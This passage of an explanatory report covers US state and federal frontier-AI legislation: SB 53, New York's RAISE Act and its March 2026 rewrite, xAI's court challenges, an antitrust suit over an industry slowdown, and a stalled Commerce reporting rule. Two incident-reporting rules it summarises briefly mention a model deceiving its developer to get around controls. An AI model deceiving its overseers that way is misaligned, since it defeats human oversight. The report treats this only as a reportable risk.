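- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it led to death or injury.

The committee wrote that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". This official statement is good evidence that opponents influenced the text, though it doesn't identify who asked for which cut. The San Francisco Public Press requested Wiener's correspondence with industry to find out, but legislative officials declined to release it. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts such letters.

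The same outlet described the new incident rules as "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". That is mostly fair. If a thief copies a model's weights and uses them months later to help build a weapon, the developer need not report the theft until someone is hurt. But developers must report one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could also learn of risks before any harm from developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally due every three months.

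Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly, and it had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In a letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise what it and its main competitors already did. It warned that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The bill would therefore have placed relatively little burden on Anthropic while holding its rivals to the same rules.

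Business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed California's SB 53, but no frontier developer registered as an opponent. A developer can therefore benefit from a campaign against a bill without publicly opposing it. CCIA, a trade group also active in the federal preemption debate, joined TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce in opposing SB 53 unless its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it further. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error.

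These three groups also objected that the bill required too little of small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message. Yet the higher revenue threshold, one of the September changes, exempted more small companies from the main duties, so the amendments did not follow the trade groups' letter on every point. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

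### Why New York bargains in December

New York's legislature usually finishes its session in June, but the governor can take until the end of the year to act on the bills it passed. Once a bill reaches her, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. By custom, legislators send a bill only when her office asks for it, so she largely decides when the ten days begin. The RAISE Act passed both chambers on 12 June 2025 and reached Governor Hochul 180 days later, on 9 December, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025).

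Chapter amendments are changes that legislators promise to make in the next session in return for the governor's signature. They were first used mainly to fix technical errors, but Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, made them a tool for changing policy. Bragg and Mellins (2024) found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice Cuomo's rate. She vetoed about one in eight.

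Late bargaining suits the governor. By December the legislature has gone home, so its members can't easily hold a hearing on her proposals or override a veto. The talks involve her office, legislative leaders, their staff and the bill's sponsors, but not most of the 213 members who voted on the bill. Few New Yorkers follow state politics over the holidays. When she signs, the press reports that the state has a new law, but the text that will replace much of it may not appear until January. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that most of his colleagues think a bill is probably dead if nobody has negotiated it by Christmas.

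The procedure also lets the governor make the final offer. Suppose again that strictness is measured from 0 to 10, with the status quo at 1, and that the governor's ideal is 3 and the legislators' is 6. If she could only sign or veto, they could send her a 5, which is no further from her ideal than the status quo. If she can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer after they have voted, she can propose a 3, and they will accept because 3 is closer to 6 than 1 is. Her power to propose amendments therefore moves the law from 5 to 3.

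State bills on other subjects are weakened this way too. In 2023 New York legislators voted to create a public database of the people who own limited liability companies. A real estate group objected, and Governor Hochul's office negotiated an amendment that limited access to law enforcement and regulators. Reinvent Albany, one of the bill's main supporters, said it would have preferred a veto because the public would have seen what happened. Hoylman-Sigal, who sponsored the bill, preferred the amendment because he could return to the issue later.

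Hochul defends late deals by saying that legislators pass some 500 bills in little more than a week and leave no time to negotiate beforehand. A spokesman for Cuomo told Bragg and Mellins that a late deal can be better than passing and vetoing the same bill every year.

Legislators who promise to amend a bill in exchange for the governor's signature could refuse to pass the amendment once the bill is signed. No law prevents this, but no legislature has tried it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). After a broken promise, a governor would probably be less willing to sign the next bill on the same terms.

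### The RAISE Act before and after

The RAISE Act's sponsors had already weakened the bill before the June vote by removing a requirement for annual outside audits and protections for employees who reported risks. Both provisions appear in an earlier version on the New York State Senate website. The bill that legislators passed in June contained neither, although Cooley's comparison of the two laws attributes their removal to Hochul's later amendment. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, explained that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

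In December, Hochul's office proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. Two people who had seen the proposal described it to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and one summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that companies had been urging her to bring the two laws closer together.

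The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so a copy of it would have given New York little except the power for its own attorney general to enforce the same rules. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between that offer and a veto. Sponsors have little to lose by refusing a deal that gives them almost nothing, which may help explain why Hochul eventually made concessions.

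The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, instead of California's 15 days, and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, as Hochul had proposed. New York would also get an oversight office with the power to make rules. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* recounts these talks.

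Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the text legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

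| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, repeat violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| What triggers an incident report | Critical harm, or events such as theft of weights that give demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model's deception of its developer that shows materially greater risk |
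| Developers covered | Over $100 million in total spent on computing power to train frontier models | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Date of effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment replaced every section of the original, and some of the new provisions are stricter. A catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the original. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, disclose their owners, and help pay for the new office.

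The new coverage rule matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a start-up has annual revenue of $50 million and has spent $150 million training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the June text, it would have had to follow all the rules for large developers, including the ban on unsafe releases. Now it would only have to publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents. The section on penalties mentions only large developers, so it may not apply if the start-up fails to do this. The amendment also dropped a provision on smaller models trained on the output of larger ones (distillation). One of Lapowsky's sources said this let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek "off the hook".

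The June text also expressly allowed the attorney general to seek a court injunction, such as one to stop the release of an unsafe model, but the amended section on violations mentions only fines. With the ban also gone, a company could publish an assessment showing serious risk and still release the model if it had followed its own published framework.

The stricter version was briefly in force on paper. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that it took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Eight days later, the amendment postponed the law to 2027.

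### Pressure, and the case for matching laws

Hochul's approval memo criticised the original bill for imposing broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) also quotes her argument that New York and California should share a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged. In January 2026, Newsom called California's law "a template for the nation". The industry group Tech:NYC praised the coordination between states in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

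There is a reasonable case for states matching each other's AI laws. If two states define an incident differently, a company has to run two reporting systems, and its lawyers may spend time on the differences that would be better spent on safety work. Matching laws also weaken the argument that Congress must step in to end a patchwork of state rules.

But the laws could also have been made similar by moving California's towards New York's stricter text. Companies don't always need identical rules to run a single compliance system, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline if the definitions match. New York's ban on unsafe releases is harder to reconcile this way, because California had nothing like it.

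Gounardes described the talks differently, telling the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and industry groups had worked together to disparage the bill. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. Gounardes also confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reports, saying, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

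It is hard to judge how much the pressure influenced Hochul. One of Lapowsky's sources, who disliked her proposal, guessed that the political action committee had "scared her". Her spokesperson said donations didn't affect her decisions. People on both sides helped her raise money, including Bores, who co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in about $250,000. Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the wording in RAISE. If so, she wasn't simply passing on that group's demands, although other companies may have wanted more.

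On the day of the signing, the sponsors issued *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate release that presented the result as a victory won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". It didn't mention the agreement to rewrite the law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Bores later argued that the final version proved California's SB 53 was not a ceiling on AI safety. The reporting deadline and the new office supported his argument, but the final law lacked the ban on unsafe releases, the provision that most clearly went beyond California's law.

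### A bill withdrawn in Utah

A state bill can also fail because its sponsor withdraws it. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who opposed a three-year federal freeze on state laws, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026. Keith reports the withdrawal without giving a reason, so it can't be attributed to industry lobbying or any other opposition.

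Outsiders often struggle to tell why a sponsor withdrew a bill, because sponsors don't have to publish their reasons as a governor does in a veto message. A sponsor may lack the votes, face objections from party leaders or the governor, or need more time. Time is especially short in Utah, where the regular session lasts 45 days.

Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session, and it may return stronger. At the 1 December panel on preemption, he said that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits, which the sponsors in California and New York had given up. The legislators still had to work out how to keep auditors independent when the companies being audited choose and pay them.

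## What can a lawsuit do to an AI law?

Opponents who fail to stop an AI law in the legislature can still ask a judge to block it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), has asked federal judges to block a California law on training data and a Minnesota law on fake nude images. The trial judges refused, and xAI appealed in both cases.

### From complaint to final judgment

A company starts a case by filing a complaint against the official who enforces the law, usually the state's attorney general. If the law is about to take effect, the company can ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts days or weeks, and for a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. Whoever loses the injunction ruling can appeal at once, and the company can request a separate injunction for the duration of the appeal. The two sides then exchange evidence. The judge holds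 a trial or, if nobody disputes the important facts, grants summary judgment without one. The loser can then appeal.

A lawsuit can take years. Oregon passed a law on drug-price disclosure in 2018, and the drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, sued in December 2019. A district judge ruled for PhRMA in February 2024. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed his ruling 18 months later in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

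With final judgments so far off, a great deal depends on the preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) restated it, whoever wants the injunction must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
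- the balance of hardships favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

Courts in the Ninth Circuit also accept "serious questions" about the merits as enough if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the company's favor and the company meets the other two requirements.

Irreparable harm is harm that a court can't put right later, for example by awarding money. Being forced to publish a secret qualifies more easily than the cost of writing a report. Since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable. A strong free-speech claim can therefore help a company show both that it is likely to win and that it faces irreparable harm.

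### How a suit can delay or soften a law

In 2024, business groups sued over two California climate laws. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to report their climate-related financial risks, and SB 253 requires those with over $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. A district judge refused an injunction in August 2025. On 18 November, six weeks before the first SB 261 reports were due, the Ninth Circuit halted that law during the appeal. The judges gave no reasons, according to WilmerHale's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025). They took almost a year to publish their opinion on the law. Even if they had upheld it then, companies would already have missed the first deadline without penalty.

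Dechert's *Enforcement Of California Climate Disclosure Law Paused* (2025) reports that the state regulator also moved the first SB 253 deadline from June to August 2026. The deadline later moved to November. Agencies postpone deadlines for many reasons, so the lawsuit may not have caused these delays.

A suit can also soften a law by giving the state a reason to defend a lenient reading of it. If a company complains that a disclosure rule is too vague or exposes its secrets, the attorney general has a reason to tell the judge that a short, general document is enough. It would then be awkward for the state to demand more from companies later. States can also agree not to enforce a law while a judge considers the case. The Minnesota judge asked the two sides to try to agree on this, but they failed.

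Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws stop and start unpredictably while models become more capable. He makes the point in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether a court upholds a law dictating what a company must publish may depend on which of three levels of review the judge applies.

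Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech by its content. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about outdoor signs, the state must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test.

Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements promoting the use of electricity. To survive, the ban had to directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

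The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which let Ohio require a lawyer to say in his advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under this test, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a state interest and not unduly burdensome.

Companies used to have little chance of defeating factual disclosure rules because judges usually applied *Zauderer*. That changed after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two other California laws, one requiring social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and one requiring online services to assess the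 risk of children seeing harmful content.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that present a product as harmful than of those that explain how it works, though they say this is not a formal rule. Still, a state's case is strongest when it requires a company to disclose facts about its product, and weakest when it requires the company's opinion on a disputed subject.

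### Trade secrets, vagueness and interstate commerce

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that companies had given to a federal agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it secret, but not if the company knew when it submitted the data that the agency might disclose it.

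Where there was no such promise, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic damage, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that AI developers could hardly have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. This theory is also a weak way to block a law, because the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that there is no basis for blocking a taking while the owner has an adequate way to get compensation.

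California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt trade secrets from disclosure, which makes the laws easier to defend in court but lets developers publish less. Oregon's drug-price law has a similar exemption, except when the public interest requires disclosure. According to PhRMA, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets under the Oregon law by December 2023. The state had not published any of them when the Ninth Circuit ruled on the law in 2025.

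A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it gave states more leeway with business rules because companies can study a law in advance and ask regulators what it means. Judges are stricter when a vague law threatens speech. States can often fix vagueness by listing what they require or issuing guidance.

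Companies can also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between the states. A state can rarely favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats them alike normally stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

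A developer that trains one model for the whole country could argue that a single state's rules end up governing everyone. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although almost all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the law just because it changed business practices elsewhere. A challenger would also have difficulty portraying SB 53 as protecting local companies from outsiders, because many leading frontier developers are based in California.

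### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI used the speech, trade-secret and vagueness theories against AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build them. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. It covers systems released since January 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

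AB2013 has no enforcement section, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. OpenAI and Anthropic published general summaries of their training data. xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day.

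Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had standing (the right to bring the case) because it didn't want to disclose more and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too general, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI had said that datasets could be valuable to AI companies, but had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

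He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. The list of topics, though not exhaustive, also made "high-level summary" clearer.

The speech claim came closest to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* gives Bernal's reasoning at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. xAI said California really wanted to influence models' output by exposing biased training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the language about bias came from a labour federation that backed the bill.

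The judge was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Evidence might later show that the summaries don't help consumers much, or that California asked for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim but had not shown it was likely to.

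xAI appealed. Bonta called the required disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also urged the court to reject xAI's First Amendment claim at this stage and give states substantial leeway to require accurate information about products.

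A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures. They do not appear to have ruled by early December. If xAI loses this appeal, it can still return to the district court, gather evidence and seek a final judgment against the law.

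### The climate ruling

The Ninth Circuit had decided the climate case nine days before that hearing. A divided panel allowed some of California's disclosure requirements and found that others probably violate the First Amendment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the ruling.

For now, the court upheld SB 253's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges treated these reports as commercial speech because they give investors facts about the company. They applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

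SB 253 also requires companies to report emissions from suppliers, customers and others they don't control. The panel held that this reporting was too far removed from a company's own business to be commercial speech, and that the requirement probably fails strict scrutiny. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without this requirement. If it can't, the state could lose the whole law, including the duties the Ninth Circuit just allowed.

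SB 261, the climate-risk law, also probably fails strict scrutiny. It would require companies to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these as value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

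The line between facts and judgements is less clear than this suggests. In the drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit had upheld a rule that made manufacturers explain why they raised a price. That takes some judgement, but the court treated it as commercial speech because it concerned particular products on the market. One judge dissented, arguing that companies should not have to disclose their pricing strategy.

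### What this could mean for the frontier laws

As of early December 2026, none of the three state frontier laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) appears to have faced a lawsuit of its own. Colorado's 2024 AI law did face one, but it dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring. The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, but for now the main legal threat to the frontier laws is the precedent that xAI's case could set.

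The frontier laws require developers to state both facts and judgements. The facts include when a developer released a model and who tested it. A developer's assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to the predictions that SB 261 requires. But that assessment concerns the developer's own product and doesn't require a forecast of future laws or public opinion.

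Bernal called the training-data summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose a model. That reasoning could be harder to apply to frontier laws, which mainly protect the public, including people who never use AI, from catastrophes. A state could answer that customers and investors also care whether a model is safe, but it would need to persuade a judge that this is enough.

The table sets out the likely consequences of each level of review. It is an inference from the rulings on other laws.

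| Level of review | Published safety frameworks and risk assessments | Incident reports to the state and outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*Zauderer*) | Would probably survive if the judge finds them factual and uncontroversial | Would probably survive |
| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*) | Could survive if the state shows that publication directly helps and that it asks for no more than necessary | Would probably survive, though companies could dispute the details |
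| Strict | Risk assessments would probably fail, and factual sections would be in danger too | Safer than public statements, but not immune |

Courts may review reports to a regulator less strictly because Bernal distinguished them from statements that a company must make directly to the public. Illinois's audit requirement also partly regulates conduct, since the developer has to hire an outside auditor and open its records. A duty to publish the auditor's findings would be easier to attack as compelled speech.

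Under *Central Hudson*, a state could therefore win and still spend years defending the details of its law. Strict scrutiny would be far more damaging. But a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial judges in California, not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. Transformer's headline claim that the case could kill all AI transparency laws is too strong unless other appeals courts or the Supreme Court adopt the same view. Transformer also quotes supporters of the law who expect California to win.

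### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI's Minnesota case has so far turned on timing. The state's law bans AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Legislators approved it by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked for emergency relief on 29 July, three days before the law took effect.

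xAI argued that the law restricts too much speech. It objected that the ban covers images whose subjects had consented and that companies get no protection for making good-faith efforts to prevent misuse, according to Fortune (2026). Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July. In the order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), he wrote that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

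On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, again largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes both parts of the ruling. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, so his ruling is not much of a guide to how strong xAI's argument is.

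Five days later he also refused to block the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, which in February upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to request one (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

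The law changed xAI's chatbot, Grok, in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

Waiting to sue doesn't always decide the outcome. xAI sued 15 months after California enacted AB 2013, but Bernal refused to block the law because of the merits of xAI's case, not the delay. A company planning a challenge still has good reason to sue early, particularly in the Eighth Circuit.

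### When an injunction protects only the plaintiff

In Minnesota, xAI asked the judge to stop enforcement only against itself, and a federal judge would now have trouble granting anything broader. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack authority to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If an injunction covers only one developer, the state can still enforce the law against its competitors.

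Opponents can get wider protection by suing through a trade association, which may obtain relief for its members, or by bringing a class action. A successful case also makes other companies more likely to sue, and they can cite the ruling. The state might then stop enforcing the law altogether to avoid more litigation, though it would not have to.

How much of the law a company attacks matters too. A facial challenge is a claim that the law is generally invalid, while an as-applied challenge concerns only how it affects the plaintiff. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a company bringing a facial challenge on free-speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office used this requirement against xAI, arguing that the company had effectively conceded that the ban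 had many lawful uses.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Lawsuits can also threaten limits that AI companies set together. On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they said would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

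The complaint centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him that day. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down by agreement, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

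That distinction comes from the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest competitors agreed to act alike, not just that they acted alike. Public support for Amodei's idea is some evidence of an agreement, but executives can endorse a slowdown without promising one another to carry it out.

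If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, its safety purpose may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. The AI companies could try to argue that a narrow agreement on safety tests differs from a general slowdown. They also remain largely free to lobby together for a government limit, under a line of cases that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

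Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would give companies only limited protection, because private plaintiffs could still bring cases like this one. The companies would need a defence based on a statute to stop those cases.

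## Where do AI rules stall inside agencies?

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report quarterly on their largest training runs and safety tests. It had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office four months later, and none followed under President Trump. The proposal stalled without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

### From a statute to a binding rule

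A federal agency can issue binding rules only under powers that Congress has given it. A president can tell an agency how to use those powers, often through an executive order, but can't add to them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and considers them before issuing a final rule.

A rule can stall before the agency proposes it. The agency needs lawyers and technical staff to draft it, and Congress can refuse to pay for them or forbid spending on a particular rule. The agency must also estimate the paperwork the rule would require and either study its effect on small businesses or certify that the effect won't be significant.

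The White House reviews significant rules twice, before an agency proposes them and again before it issues the final version. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines the estimated costs and benefits and lets other departments object. A review normally takes up to 90 days, but officials can extend it. Since January 2025, agencies have also had to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, with exceptions for areas such as national security.

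Disagreement within an administration can end a rule at this stage. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. The official notice gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official quoted by Freifeld (2026) thought the administration was probably divided. Eight months later, Commerce issued restrictions aimed at a limited set of countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

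During the comment period, opponents can ask for more time. Long technical submissions also create work, because the agency has to respond to every significant point. If it ignores one, a court may find the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and set it aside.

Congress or the courts can still overturn a final rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees, and the agency then can't issue a similar one without a new law. When a new president takes office in January, Congress can use this power on rules issued since roughly the previous August. Companies can also sue. Since *Corner Post* (2024), the usual six-year time limit starts when the rule first harms the company that is suing, so a new company can challenge an old rule.

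### The Commerce reporting rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general AI models that could threaten security or public safety. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce reasoned that the military would come to rely on AI models and needed to know whether they were safe and secure. Commerce's proposed rule would only have gathered information, and would not have stopped anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

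The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would apply to any company that did a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would then send each company questions about its training plans, security, ownership of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Companies would have 30 days to answer.

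The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), the software association SIIA (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all called this estimate too low. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and the other two would have accepted reports every six months. But even at ten times the estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work. That is a small burden for a company training models on this scale, although the work would take time from specialists in several teams.

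Less frequent reports could have left the government unaware of a new model until after it was trained. Suppose a company files an annual report in January covering its plans up to July. In August it decides to train a new model, and it finishes in December. The government would first learn about the model the following January. With quarterly reports, it would have learned in October. Annual reporting would have needed a longer planning window to close this gap.

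Others disagreed about whether the rule should exist. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked Commerce to withdraw it, arguing that Biden was misusing an emergency power. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, wanted a stronger rule. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous capabilities, a confidential channel for employees and a register of large collections of AI chips.

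Some of the comments would have improved the rule from either side's point of view. Commerce had planned to receive notices about secret projects by email, and CCIA and SIIA asked for a more secure method. They also wanted a consistent way to count computing operations, because two companies could otherwise count identical training runs differently and only one would have to report. Chaudhry pointed out that average test results can hide a rare but catastrophic failure, and asked for the raw data.

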